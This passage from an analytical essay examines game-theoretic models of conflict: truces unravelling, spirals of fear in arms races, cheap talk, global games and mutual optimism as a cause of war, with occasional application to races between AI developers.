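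These comparisons are hard to interpret because players who happen to receive higher strengths fight more. Carrillo and Palfrey report that all four increases are statistically significant, but the smallest, from 56% to 61% with 140 choices in each half, would not be significant in an ordinary test of two proportions (own working). Unravelling also requires all players to keep adjusting to one another, and ten rounds of each version leave little time for that, so the evidence against slow unravelling is weaker than the evidence against fast unravelling.

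### Why people hold back

Concern for others does not explain these results well. If players disliked coming out ahead enough to prefer a truce to winning, the game would unravel in the opposite direction and nobody would fight. If they disliked it less, everyone would still fight. Neither prediction matches the moderate cut-offs that people used. Players who wanted to return a favour should have fought less after seeing their opponent retreat, but second movers fought slightly more than first movers. Carrillo and Palfrey therefore focus on three kinds of imperfect reasoning.

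One is noisy choice, in which people usually pick the better action but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone chooses with this kind of noise and allows for the noise in everyone else's choices. A player who chooses without seeing the opponent's move knows that the decision may not matter. If 40% of opponents hold back, a given mistake lowers that player's payoff, on average, by only 40% as much as it would for a second mover who has seen the opponent hold back, a 2.5-fold difference (own working). Second movers should therefore make fewer mistakes, and their choices in the experiment did fit threshold strategies more closely. Noise alone explains the weakest players' choices poorly, though, because it implies that they fight more often than they did.

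The cognitive hierarchy model instead gives an account based on limited depth of reasoning. Some players don't think about their opponents at all, others respond to those players, and so on. If players at the lowest level fight half the time whatever their strength, players at the next level use a cut-off of M. If the lowest-level players instead pick a cut-off at random, those at the next level use 1 − √(1 − M), which is 0.29 when a truce is worth 0.5 and 0.22 when it is worth 0.39. Carrillo and Palfrey found that the version with random cut-offs fitted better.

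To fit the data, however, this version has to put about 61% of players on the lowest rung (own working, from the average depth that Carrillo and Palfrey estimate across all the sessions). It therefore explains most of the behaviour as random, with little reasoning of any depth. The model also predicts that cut-offs will cluster around a few values and that the order of moves won't matter. In the experiment, cut-offs varied smoothly from about 20 to 60, and second movers tended to set lower ones.

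Eyster and Rabin (2005) give the remaining explanation in *Cursed Equilibrium*. They assume that people correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. A fully "cursed" player in the compromise game knows how many opponents will retreat but treats them as a random sample of all opponents. Such a player with strength s expects to beat a fraction s of them and therefore fights if s is above M.

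A fully cursed player would use the same cut-off under the consent rule, again by treating the relevant opponents as average (own working). Someone reasoning correctly would never insist under the consent rule and would always fight when either side can force the race. The same mistake could therefore explain why people in experiments accept too many bets and start too few fights.

Partial neglect preserves fewer truces. Carrillo and Palfrey let α measure the degree of neglect, so a player gives weight α to the naive chance of winning and 1 − α to the correct one. When both sides use the cut-off t, a player with strength t would beat every opponent who retreats, so the correct chance is 1 and the naive chance is t. The player is indifferent when αt + (1 − α) = M, which gives a cut-off of t = 1 − (1 − M)/α. If α is at most 1 − M, the cut-off is 0 and everyone fights.

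Players who allow for half of the link between strength and retreat therefore fight as often as perfect reasoners when a truce is worth 0.5, as do players who allow for only 39% of the link when a truce is worth 0.39. In a fully decisive contest, truces survive only if neglect is severe.

By itself, this theory also fails to match the experiment. Its cut-offs can't be higher than M, but many players with strengths above M retreated. Carrillo and Palfrey got their best fit by combining neglect with noisy choice. Across all sessions, they estimate α at 0.85, well above the level at which truces disappear. The combined model has one more adjustable number than noisy choice alone, but the fit improves by much more than the extra number can explain. A model that combines noise with limited depth has just as many adjustable numbers and fits only slightly better than noise alone.

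However, most of the improvement from adding neglect to noise comes from the sessions in which a truce was worth 0.39. In the sequential rounds with a truce worth 0.5, the model of limited depth fits marginally better than the combination of neglect and noise. The results suggest that neglect played a large role, but they do not show that everyone made the same mistake.

### Seeing a rival hold back

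Original cursed equilibrium also handles the order of moves poorly. A cursed player who has watched an opponent retreat still treats that opponent as average, although seeing the retreat should make its meaning clearer. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, modify the theory so that people draw inferences from what they observe but overlook the same information when they have to imagine it. They cite voting and auction experiments that show this pattern. Araujo, Wang and Wilson likewise note that earlier research identified sequential decisions as an important predictor of whether people adapt to selection.

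Applied to the compromise game, Cohen and Li's theory predicts a cut-off of M for first movers and M² for second movers, who realise that a retreat indicates weakness. With a truce worth 0.5, the predicted cut-offs were 50 and 25 in the experiment's units, and the observed medians were 42 and 38. With a truce worth 0.39, the predictions were 39 and 15, and the medians were 42.5 and 36 (predictions are own working). Second movers were more aggressive, as the theory implies, but the difference was much smaller than predicted and only marginally significant once Carrillo and Palfrey allowed for differences in strength. Seeing a rival hold back seems to have helped people a little with the inference, but most still missed much of it.

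Another difficulty is that an equilibrium theory assumes people know how their opponents behave. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) ask why people experienced enough to know this would keep making mistakes that hurt them. They propose a version in which players neglect the link between others' actions and their information, but needn't predict correctly how often others will take each action. In such games a player can often make the other's choice irrelevant, so almost any behaviour can be a best reply to some belief about what the other will do. Cohen and Li therefore require players, in the first round of reasoning, to give every possible action some chance.

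That requirement is enough to fix the cut-off in the compromise game. A fully cursed player who thinks the opponent might retreat should fight above M, whether the chance of a retreat is 5% or 95% (own working). Further reasoning about the opponent doesn't change the cut-off, because the player keeps treating those who retreat as average. In the cognitive hierarchy model, by contrast, higher-level players correctly infer that those who retreat are weaker than average, and set lower cut-offs.

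Cohen and Li's point matters for races because many important contests happen only once. They mention the purchase of a company, the auction of an offshore oil tract and a litigant's decision to settle or go to trial. Participants in a contest for a major new technology also have few chances to learn from earlier rounds, and experience elsewhere may not make up for that. Cohen and Li cite an experiment by Dyer and colleagues in which managers of construction firms, who bid for real contracts, suffered the winner's curse in the laboratory as badly as students did.

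Other evidence suggests that people do allow for what another player's choice reveals. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, compared games in which only one of two players has private information with games in which neither does, and found stark differences in behaviour. More people made the inference when they were certain of the other player's strategy. In the compromise game, someone who understands that weak opponents retreat still has to guess how weak those opponents are, which depends on the cut-offs that other people have chosen.

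Ali and colleagues also found that people respond more to adverse selection, where the other player's choice is bad news, than to advantageous selection, where it is good news. Insisting on a contest under the consent rule involves adverse selection, because the opponents who also insist are strong, while breaking a truce involves advantageous selection, because the opponents who accept one are weak. If this finding carries over to these games, people should learn to refuse contests they are likely to lose more readily than they learn to attack rivals who hold back.

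## When fear of the other side spreads from a few aggressive types to all

In the compromise game, truces unravel because a side that accepts one is probably weak. Peace can also unravel through fear, even when neither side infers anything about the other's strength. Suppose each side privately knows only its own cost of arming, so the only thing that matters to it about its rival is how likely the rival is to arm. If a few types will arm whatever happens, slightly milder types may arm to protect themselves, which gives still milder types a reason to do the same.

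Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and illustrates it with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defence. Schelling asked whether a small temptation on each side to attack first could grow this way into an attack that neither wanted, even if both reasoned correctly.

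### Schelling's search for a multiplier

In the first model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack gives the attacker 0.5 and the victim −0.5, and if both attack, each gets 0. Each side may also attack irrationally or by mistake, with a probability both sides know. With these payoffs, a side should hold back as long as its rival's probability is below 50%. If both probabilities are 20%, nobody attacks on purpose, although the risk of irrational or mistaken attacks lowers the value of peace from 1 to 0.64. If one side's probability is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side expects this and attacks too. The danger therefore either stays at the level set by irrational and mistaken attacks or jumps to certainty.

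Fear doesn't build up gradually here because each side knows how much risk the other will tolerate. If the accidents alone would not make either side attack, neither has to worry that the other will attack in self-defence, so there is no further second-guessing.

Schelling did find gradual growth in other settings. One is a committee that votes on whether to attack and whose members tolerate different levels of risk. As an enemy attack becomes more likely, more members vote to strike first, which makes the enemy's committee more nervous. Another is an unreliable warning system. A side that demands less evidence before retaliating misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. When its rival becomes more dangerous, it should accept more false alarms, but this makes it more dangerous to the rival. Depending on the numbers, the process settles at a higher level of danger or runs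 out of control. If the two sides were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to use identical systems, they would do best to agree to have no warning system.

The committee comes closest to the later theory because its members differ in how easily they become frightened, just as the possible types of a single rival do.

### From a few aggressive types to everyone

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two sides that each choose whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 0. A side that arms bears a cost that only it knows, and it gains m if its rival is unarmed. An unarmed side loses d if its rival arms. The two sides' costs are independent and can include domestic politics, a leader's moral scruples and other uses for the money. Even the highest possible cost is below d, so either side would arm if it were certain that its rival would.

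Types with costs below m arm whatever they expect the rival to do. All other types prefer peace to arming, as long as the rival also wants peace. If both costs were public and above m, peace and an arms race would both be equilibria, and the two sides would only have to settle on the better one. Private information can eliminate the peaceful equilibrium.

Suppose a side thinks its rival will arm with probability p. If it arms, it expects m(1 − p) minus its cost. If it holds back, it expects −pd. Arming is better when its cost is below m + (d − m)p. If the rival arms whenever its own cost is below x, then p is F(x), the share of types with costs below x. The best reply is therefore a threshold strategy with the cut-off

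m + (d − m)F(x).

A higher cut-off means more fighting here, unlike in the earlier games, because the types with low costs are the aggressive ones.

Let d = 1 and m = 0.02, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Only 2.5% of types would arm if they were sure the rival would not. Starting from a rival who never arms, the cost below which a type arms rises from 0.02 to 0.045, 0.075 and 0.111 in successive rounds. Each increase is over a fifth larger than the last, and every type arms from the twelfth round. With m = 0.001, only one type in 800 would arm if sure the rival would not, but every type arms from the twenty-fourth round (own working).

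Baliga and Sjöström give a condition, which they call the multiplier condition, under which escalation is certain. If a type with cost x expects every type with a lower cost to arm, its expected loss from holding back is F(x)d. The condition holds when this loss is at least x for every possible cost x. An arms race is then the only equilibrium, provided m is above zero. If the condition fails for some x and m is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types hold back. Evenly spread costs satisfy the condition as long as the highest cost is below d, and so do distributions in which low costs are more common than high ones.

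Fear stops spreading when low-cost types are rare enough. If the share of types with costs below x is (x/0.8)², few types have low costs, so the cut-off stops at about 0.021 and fewer than one type in a thousand arms. But an arms race remains possible if each side comes to believe the other will arm with a probability above about 62%, because further replies would then raise the cut-off until everyone armed (own working).

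Types that will never arm can also stop the process, though the 2004 model rules them out. If costs are spread evenly up to 1.25, a fifth of types have costs above d and would not arm even if they were certain that the rival was arming. The cut-off then settles at about 0.093, with about 7% of types arming, even if the rival starts by always arming. The result is sensitive to the highest cost. If it is 1.05, about 29% of types arm, and if it is 1, all of them do (own working).

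In their 2009 paper, Baliga and Sjöström allow for committed types at both ends and describe two opposing spirals. The most aggressive types frighten those slightly milder than themselves, while the most peaceful types reassure those slightly more aggressive. The two spirals meet at a moderate cut-off. In the example with costs up to 0.8, nobody is peaceful enough to start the reassuring spiral.

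The neglect that preserved truces in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment would not stop fear from spreading in the arms race. Only the rival's action matters there, so even a fully "cursed" player arms exactly when a perfect reasoner would. Shallow reasoning would limit the spread. If everybody stopped after two rounds, fewer than 6% of types would arm in the example with costs up to 0.8 (own working). Few people in the betting experiments managed even two steps, so leaders seem unlikely to work through twelve in their heads. Fear might spread more easily between states that react to each other's military budgets every year, although they would also learn about each other as they did so.

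### Making one side's cost public

Baliga and Sjöström show that fear can't spread this way if either side's cost is common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that side 2's cost is 0.3. Side 1 might still be one of the 2.5% of types that always arm, but this risk is too small to make side 2 arm. Side 1 knows this, so it has no reason to arm out of fear.

In the example with costs up to 0.8, making side 2's cost public allows a peaceful equilibrium whenever that cost is above about 0.045, which is 94% of the time. If the sides play that equilibrium whenever it exists, neither arms in about 92% of all pairings, compared with none when both costs are private (own working). An arms race also remains an equilibrium, so disclosure doesn't guarantee peace.

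The opposite happens in the compromise game, where making strengths public leads the stronger side to fight. Whether openness helps therefore depends on what a side reveals. An AI developer that wanted a competitor to trust its promise to pause would do better to show that it has little to gain from racing than to show how far ahead it is.

### How talk can restore peace

Negotiation seems unlikely to help, because every type wants its rival to stay unarmed, whether or not it plans to arm. All types therefore seem to have a reason to send the same reassuring message, and nobody should believe it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race still follows with certainty under the obvious scheme for making messages informative, in which types with costs below some level announce themselves as hawks and the rest as doves.

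They found an equilibrium that works by putting the most and least aggressive types in the same group, so only the types in between call themselves hawks. The example below uses d = 1, m = 0.02 and costs spread evenly up to 0.8 (my calculation from their equations).

| Cost of arming | Share of types | Message | What the side then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.143 | 18% | Dove | Arms |
| 0.143 to 0.224 | 10% | Hawk | Holds back if the rival also said "hawk", otherwise arms |
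| Above 0.224 | 72% | Dove | Holds back if the rival also said "dove", otherwise arms |

The most aggressive types want as many unarmed rivals as possible, so they call themselves doves, which leaves 72% of rivals unarmed instead of the 10% that a hawkish message would leave. The mildest types also call themselves doves, because a hawkish message would lead to an arms race with 90% of rivals, and arming is expensive for them.

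The types in between care most about matching the rival's action. A side with a cost of 0.2 expects to lose 0.180 if it says "hawk", 0.186 if it says "dove" and then arms, and 0.199 if it says "dove" and then holds back against other doves (own working). These small differences are enough to separate the groups.

Talk works because it removes the types that would have passed the fear on. After two dovish messages, the chance that the rival will arm is about one in five. This would frighten any side with a cost below 0.214, but every peaceful dove has a cost above 0.224. Neither side arms in 53% of pairings, both arm in 21%, and only one arms in 26%. With m = 0.001, the share in which neither arms rises to about 85% (own working). Baliga and Sjöström prove that a small enough m can bring this share as close to 100% as desired, so allowing talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from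 one to almost zero.

This means that aggressive types posing as mild sometimes exploit the mild types. No pattern of talk can prevent that exploitation without making an arms race certain, because an aggressive type that revealed itself would only alert its rival. Even so, every type does better with talk than without it.

Baliga and Sjöström see similar tactics in history. They describe Britain's attempts in 1912 to avert a naval race with Germany as sincerely dovish. Hitler acted as an insincere dove when he signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited his fleet to 35% of Britain's. Ronald Reagan took a hawkish line with the Soviet Union and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the three roles, but they are weak evidence that the leaders were playing this equilibrium.

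Rivals might not find this equilibrium either. They could ignore each other's messages, in which case everyone arms, or settle on a different pattern of talk that produces peace only about half the time even when m is tiny. Talk also can't fix an unreliable warning system of the kind Schelling described.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, report their earlier finding that outsiders who are hawkish extremists can set off a spiral of fear by sending messages. They also cite Acharya and Ramsay (2013), who found that communication might not defuse tensions in a model where the two sides' types are closely related.

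### When fear makes a side back down

In games of deterrence such as Chicken, a clash is worse than giving way, so the best-reply curve slopes down. Suppose a clash is worse than being caught off guard by 1, and each side's private gain from attacking is spread evenly between −0.25 and 1.25. A side should attack if its gain is greater than the probability that its rival attacks. If the rival attacks whenever its gain is positive, the side should attack only if its own gain is above 0.83. The best reply to that cut-off is 0.28, followed by 0.65 and 0.40, with the swings shrinking until the cut-off settles at 0.5, where half of all types attack (own working). Neither universal attack nor universal restraint is an equilibrium.

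Fear still spreads in this game, but it moves the two sides in opposite directions. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) explain that the possibility of meeting a very aggressive rival makes some types back down. This encourages more aggressive types to attack, which makes more of the others back down.

The side that everyone expects to be milder is therefore intimidated in Chicken and sets a higher cut-off for attacking, but in the arms race it feels more threatened and sets a lower one. If the two sides in an arms race turn out to have the same moderate hostility, the supposedly milder side may be the only one that attacks.

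The technology of war partly determines which game two rivals are playing. In a model of disputes over territory, Baliga and Sjöström find that each side's fear increases the other's when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. When the losses are very large, the game is more like Chicken, because a threatened side would rather concede, assuming it has the chance. They note that if a surprise attack led automatically to war, fear could spiral even when those losses were high.

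The analysis also covers a rising power whose military strength is common knowledge. As it grows stronger, it becomes more aggressive and the established power becomes more cautious. If the established power was much stronger to begin with, a small shift in strength raises the risk of conflict, but once the rising power is strong enough, the risk falls.

### What knowledge of the relative lead does to the spiral

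So far the two sides' costs have been independent, but in a technology race they would often be correlated. Two laboratories that use the same published research may have similar costs of continuing. If being ahead lowers the cost of continuing, however, a low cost for one side suggests a high cost for the other.

A more general condition covers all these cases. Suppose every type with a cost below x arms. The side exactly at the cut-off puts some probability on its rival having a cost below x, given what its own cost tells it. Call this probability F(x|x). As long as best replies are thresholds, the cut-off keeps rising only while

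x < m + (d − m)F(x|x).

When costs are independent, F(x|x) equals F(x), which is small when x is small. Fear therefore starts low, and whether it spreads depends on how common low-cost types are.

When costs are very similar, F(x|x) is near one half almost everywhere, because a side knows that its rival's cost is close to its own but can't tell which is lower. Baliga and Sjöström (2007), in *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, an early draft of their 2009 paper, work through an example in which each side's type is a shared value plus an independent error. For any two types s and t, the probability that a side of type s assigns to its rival being below t and the probability that a side of type t assigns to its rival being below s add up to exactly 1, so each is one half when s equals t.

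With m = 0.02 and d = 1, the cut-off therefore rises to about 0.51 and stops, whatever the overall spread of costs. This can lead to more or less arming than with independent costs. If costs range up to 0.8, about 64% of types arm, compared with all of them when costs are independent. If costs range up to 1.25, about 41% arm, compared with 7% (own working). A mild side need not fear the most aggressive types in the whole population, since it knows its rival is about as mild as itself. But a fairly aggressive side now expects a fairly aggressive rival.

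This is an example of a result from Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). As Baliga and Sjöström summarise it, when each side receives a slightly noisy signal of the true payoffs, both choose the "risk-dominant" action as the noise shrinks towards zero. For two nearly identical sides, this is the action that does better against a rival who is equally likely to arm or hold back. The result requires some types that always arm and some that never arm, whatever the rival does. Without types that never arm, as when costs only go up to 0.8, everyone arming is also an equilibrium (own working).

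Very small errors also make the chain of reasoning long. If the two costs never differ by more than 0.02, each round of replies raises the cut-off by at most 0.02, so getting close to 0.51 takes at least two dozen rounds (own working).

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) applied the theory of global games to mutual fear and, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, showed that larger stocks of weapons can make conflict more likely by encouraging pre-emption more than deterrence. A calculation using Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 game shows how this can happen (own working). In the game, c is the loss from a clash and d is the loss from being caught off guard. When types are closely similar, a side attacks if its loss from attacking for its own sake would be less than (d − c)/2. With d = 1 and c = 0.4, this limit is 0.3. If more weapons double both c and d, the limit rises to 0.6, so more types attack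 even though war has become twice as destructive. If the new weapons can survive a first strike and mainly raise c, the limit falls.

### When one side's lead is the other's lag

Now suppose the side that is ahead has the lower cost of arming, and that the two costs always add up to the same total, so each side knows the relative lead exactly. Let the total be 0.8 and each cost be spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. A side with a cost of 0.1 then knows that its rival's cost is 0.7.

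A leader with a cost just above 0.02 has no rival further ahead to fear, because F(x|x) is 0 for every cost below 0.4, so the ordinary spiral ends as soon as it starts. But a side with a cost above 0.78 knows that its rival's cost is below 0.02 and that the rival is certain to arm. Its own cost is still below d, so it arms too. The best reply is no longer a threshold strategy, since the types furthest ahead arm because it benefits them, the types furthest behind arm from fear, and everyone in between can hold back. Only 5% of types have to arm (own working).

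In all the other pairings, each side knows both costs, and peace and an arms race are both equilibria. Knowing the lead exactly therefore removes the uncertainty that made an arms race inevitable, but the two sides still have to trust each other to choose peace.

This result no longer holds if each side can estimate its rival's cost only with a small error. A leader with a cost just above 0.02 then can't rule out that its rival is one of the frightened laggards, and its cost of arming is so low that even a slight chance of this makes it arm. Slightly stronger laggards then have reason to fear such leaders, and their fear gives the next group of leaders a reason to arm. Fear passes back and forth between leaders and laggards instead of spreading steadily upwards from the lowest costs.

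Whether the fear stops spreading depends on the sum of the two sides' costs. With errors like those in the 2007 example, the probabilities that an undecided leader and an undecided laggard give to each other arming must add up to 1. A side with cost x is undecided only if it puts this probability at (x − m)/(d − m). If the costs total 0.8, the two required probabilities add up to only about 0.78, so no such pair exists and fear spreads until every type arms. If the costs total 1.25, the required probabilities add up to 1.23 and the fear doesn't spread. The dividing line is a total cost of d + m, or 1.02 here (own working).

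The table shows how many types arm if repeated replies start from a position in which nobody does (own working).

| Relation between the two costs | Costs up to 0.8 | Costs up to 1.25 | Can more types arm in another equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | All | 7% | No |
| Closely similar | 64% | 41% | Only if costs go up to 0.8 |
| Exactly opposed | 5% | 2% | Yes |
| Opposed, with small errors | All | 2% | No |

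With costs up to 1.25, the sides furthest behind give way because arming is too expensive for them, even when they know their rivals will arm. The leaders know this, so only those with costs below 0.02 arm. A known lead is therefore much more dangerous when the side behind would still arm in response. The table covers only very small errors. With larger ones, the outcome depends on the distribution, as it does when costs are independent.

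In games of deterrence, opposed types strengthen the spiral instead. Baliga and Sjöström point out that in Chicken a mild type then expects an aggressive rival and backs down more readily, while the aggressive rival expects a mild opponent and presses harder. Closely similar types have the opposite effect, since neither side can tell which of them should give way. The 2009 paper shows that several equilibria exist if uncertainty about each side's type is small and neither has a reputation for being more hostile. A large enough public difference in hostility leaves only one, in which the side known to be more hostile attacks whenever it would gain from attacking an unresisting rival, and the other attacks only if it would do so whatever its rival did.

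## Whether both sides can rationally expect to win

Two rivals can each have good reason to expect to win, even though only one of them can. Suppose the two sides are equally likely to be ahead in a race that the leader is certain to win. Each side privately receives a signal, such as an intelligence assessment, indicating which side is ahead. Each signal has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the other. A side whose signal indicates that it is ahead should put its own chance of winning at 70%. In 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3), both sides receive such a signal, so both are 70% confident of winning (own working).

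The two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to 140%, but each side has drawn the right conclusion from what it knows. If they showed each other their signals, the evidence would cancel out and both estimates would drop to 50%.

A side with a good signal can allow for this in advance. There is a 42% chance that its rival also has a good signal, in which case the side has a 50% chance of winning. There is a 58% chance that its rival has a bad signal, in which case the side's chance is 84%. The weighted average is 70%. A rational side can therefore know that its rival may well be just as confident and still have no reason to change its estimate (own working).

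### How often both sides can be confident

Mutual optimism becomes rarer as the level of confidence rises. If a side's confidence is justified, then when it is at least 90% confident, it must be ahead at least nine times for every time it is behind. It is ahead in half of all pairings, so it can be confident and right in at most 50% of them, and confident and wrong in at most a ninth of that, or 5.6%. Whenever both sides are this confident, one of them is wrong, so both can be at least 90% confident in at most twice 5.6%, or about 11%, of pairings.

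The same steps show that, for any p above one half, both sides can be at least p confident of winning in at most (1 − p)/p of pairings. This limit is 67% for a confidence of 60%, 43% for 70% and 1% for 99%. It still holds if public evidence makes one side the favourite, as long as both sides start from the same odds (own working).

The 70% signals produce mutual optimism in only 21% of pairings, below the limit of 43%, because leaders sometimes receive bad signals and lose confidence. To reach the limit, every leader and three in seven of the sides that are behind would have to receive a good signal. An internal test that every leading project and many lagging ones pass would come close to this.

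### Why the disagreement cannot be common knowledge

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with a common prior can't hold different probabilities for the same event if those probabilities are common knowledge. The proof uses self-evident events. An event is self-evident to a person if they always know about it when it happens. In Fey and Ramsay's example, there are five possible states, and a person can tell only whether the state is one of 1 and 3 or one of 2, 4 and 5. The event "1 or 3" is self-evident to this person, but "1, 2 or 3" isn't, because in state 2 they can't rule out 4 or 5. A fact is common knowledge if it follows from an event that has happened and is self-evident to everyone involved.

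If the two sides share a prior, it cannot be common knowledge that each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. If it were, there would be some event E, self-evident to both, throughout which both were 70% confident. Side 1's information divides E into separate parts. Its chance of winning is 70% in each part, so its average over E is also 70%. The same argument gives side 2 an average of 70% over E. But only one side can win, so two chances calculated over the same event with the same prior cannot add up to more than 100%. Nor can it be common knowledge that each side thinks itself the favourite, because both averages would then be above one half.

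The 70% signals don't conflict with the theorem, because neither side's confidence is common knowledge. When both signals are good, side 1 can't rule out that side 2's is bad, and if side 2's were bad, side 2 couldn't rule out that side 1's was bad too. The sides' reasoning about each other's beliefs therefore has to include every combination of signals.

As in Milgrom and Stokey's five-state bet, rivals can each know that the other expects to win and still go on disagreeing.

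### From confidence to conflict

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made mutual optimism one of the best-known explanations of war. As Slantchev and Tarar (2011) explain in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, he reasoned that a state won't accept a peace worth less than it expects to gain by fighting. If both sides expect to gain a lot, there may be no settlement both will accept.

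James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational leaders would fight a costly war instead of settling. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. War is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 0.4. But if each is 70% confident of winning, war seems worth 0.6 to each, and no division can give them both that much. At this level of confidence, no division is acceptable to both if war costs each side less than 0.2 (own working).

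Fearon argued that private information doesn't fully explain war, because both sides could gain by sharing it and avoiding the war. But each side also gains by exaggerating its strength. A side with a bad signal would claim to have a good one to get better terms, so its rival has little reason to believe such a claim even when it is true. Fearon's other two explanations are that states may be unable to commit to an agreement, and that some prizes are hard to divide.

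### The case that rational optimism cannot cause war

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 paper tests Blainey's explanation in a setting where only mutual optimism could lead to war. In the paper, a side is optimistic if its own information makes war look better than the settlement. A side with a 40% chance of winning could therefore be optimistic if the settlement offered it only a quarter of the prize. The table compares the paper's premises with conditions in a technology race.

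| Premise | Role in the proof | In a technology race |
|---|---|---|
| The sides share a common prior | Makes their average estimates consistent | Doubtful for a new technology with no track record |
| Each side draws every inference its information allows | Keeps its estimates correct on average | Demanding, though a weaker condition is enough |
| War costs more than a settlement | Means that both can't gain from war | Fails if racing creates more value than it wastes |
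| Either side can secure the settlement alone | Means that war requires both to prefer it | Usually fails, since either side can race |
| The terms don't depend on who stood firm | Removes any reward for bluffing | Usually fails, since a side that pauses alone loses ground |
| Both sides know when war is under way | Makes the decision to fight common knowledge | Fails for secret programmes |

The proof uses the same averaging argument as the no-trade theorem. Either side could have settled, so if they fight, both must expect war to be at least as good as the settlement on average. But their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement, so the losses from fighting must make war worse than the settlement on average for at least one side.

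With the 70% signals, suppose a truce is worth 0.5 to each side, racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and a race happens only if both insist. Against a rival that always insists, a side with a good signal expects 0.65 from racing, so it should insist too. But if both sides insist only when they have good signals, they race only when both have them, and the two signals cancel out. Each side then expects 0.45 from racing, so both should refuse (own working).

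Fey and Ramsay also show that leaders don't have to be perfectly rational for this result. Suppose a leader hears from an adviser when one event happens but not when another does. A careful leader would learn from the adviser's silence. War remains impossible even if leaders miss such clues or ignore bad news, as long as they never rule out the truth and their information is nested. Information is nested if, for any two sets of possibilities a leader might be considering, either the two don't overlap or one contains the other.

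In one of the paper's examples, where the sets only partly overlap, a country will win in state 2 and lose in states 1 and 3. The probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 2. In state 2, the country's leader knows the state. In state 1, the leader thinks it is 1 or 2, and in state 3, the leader thinks it is 2 or 3. A careful leader would realise that being unsure rules out state 2, so the country will lose. This leader instead puts the chance of victory at 60% in both losing states. The rival knows only that the state is one of the three, and correctly puts its own chance at 57%. If a settlement gives each side half and war costs each less than about 0.07, both choose to fight (own working).

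### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar object that a state can't usually keep the peace on its own. In their example, neither side has private information, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side offered 0.2 would rather fight, but under the premises of the 2007 paper its rival can choose the settlement. Peace in this case doesn't depend on what either side believes about its chances.

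This is a serious difference between wars and bets, because a state that wants peace must offer terms its rival likes at least as much as war. Slantchev and Tarar add that the incentives to deceive are reversed. A strong bettor hides their strength to attract a bet, but a strong state wants to show its strength to get better terms, which gives a weak state reason to imitate it. A show of willingness to fight is therefore poor evidence of strength unless it carries a real risk of war.

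In their own model, war results from a calculated gamble. A satisfied state makes a single offer to a dissatisfied one, and a refusal means war. Suppose the dissatisfied state would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, only it knows which it is, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. It then accepts a share of no less than 0.6 if it is strong, or 0.2 if it is weak. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace. Offering 0.2 lets the satisfied state keep 0.4 more if its rival is weak but leads to war if its rival is strong. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of a strong rival is below two thirds (own working, from their formula).

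Slantchev and Tarar call the state making the offer optimistic when it is confident enough to make one that risks war, and the other state optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war happens exactly when both are optimistic.

The 2007 paper had already criticised models of this kind because the first state learns from a refusal that its rival is strong and then wants to offer more, but the rules of the game don't allow it to. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this depends on there being only two types of rival. If the rival could also be moderately strong, the first state might still be hopeful enough after a refusal to make another low offer. Threats also have force only if refusal leads to war at some point. Slantchev and Tarar show that if the first state could always reopen talks instead of fighting, it would never make a concession, and its rival would be stuck with less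 than it could expect from war.

### When either side can start the race

Fey and Ramsay later examined games in which either side can start a war. Under this rule, the 70% signals give a very different result. Suppose again that a truce is worth 0.5 to each side and racing costs each 0.05. If the rival races only when its signal is good, a side's choice matters only when the rival's signal is bad. A side with a good signal would beat such a rival 84% of the time, so it should race. A side with a bad signal would win only half the time, so it does better with a truce once the cost of racing is included. Truces therefore survive only when both signals are bad (own working).

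| Signals | Share of pairings | Each side's private estimate | Estimates if they shared signals | Consent rule | Force rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 21% | 70% and 70% | 50% and 50% | Truce | Race |
| One good, one bad | 58% | 70% and 30% | 84% and 16% | Truce | Race |
| Both bad | 21% | 30% and 30% | 50% and 50% | Truce | Truce |

Under the force rule, only one side is optimistic in nearly three quarters of the races. Fey and Ramsay (2019) prove a general version of this. In any equilibrium in which war occurs and each type makes a definite choice, war sometimes happens without mutual optimism. They also show that if even one type on one side is optimistic, any equilibrium in which each type makes a definite choice carries some risk of war. If no type is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists.

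Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, compare this to offices that pairs of graduate students share. Either student can use the switch, so lights are also on in offices with only one student. When both students are there and the light is on, that doesn't mean it is on because both are present.

Mutual optimism doesn't always lead to war. In the earlier example with poison gas and gas masks, two countries that have masks but no gas are both optimistic if war would do little damage, yet they settle peacefully.

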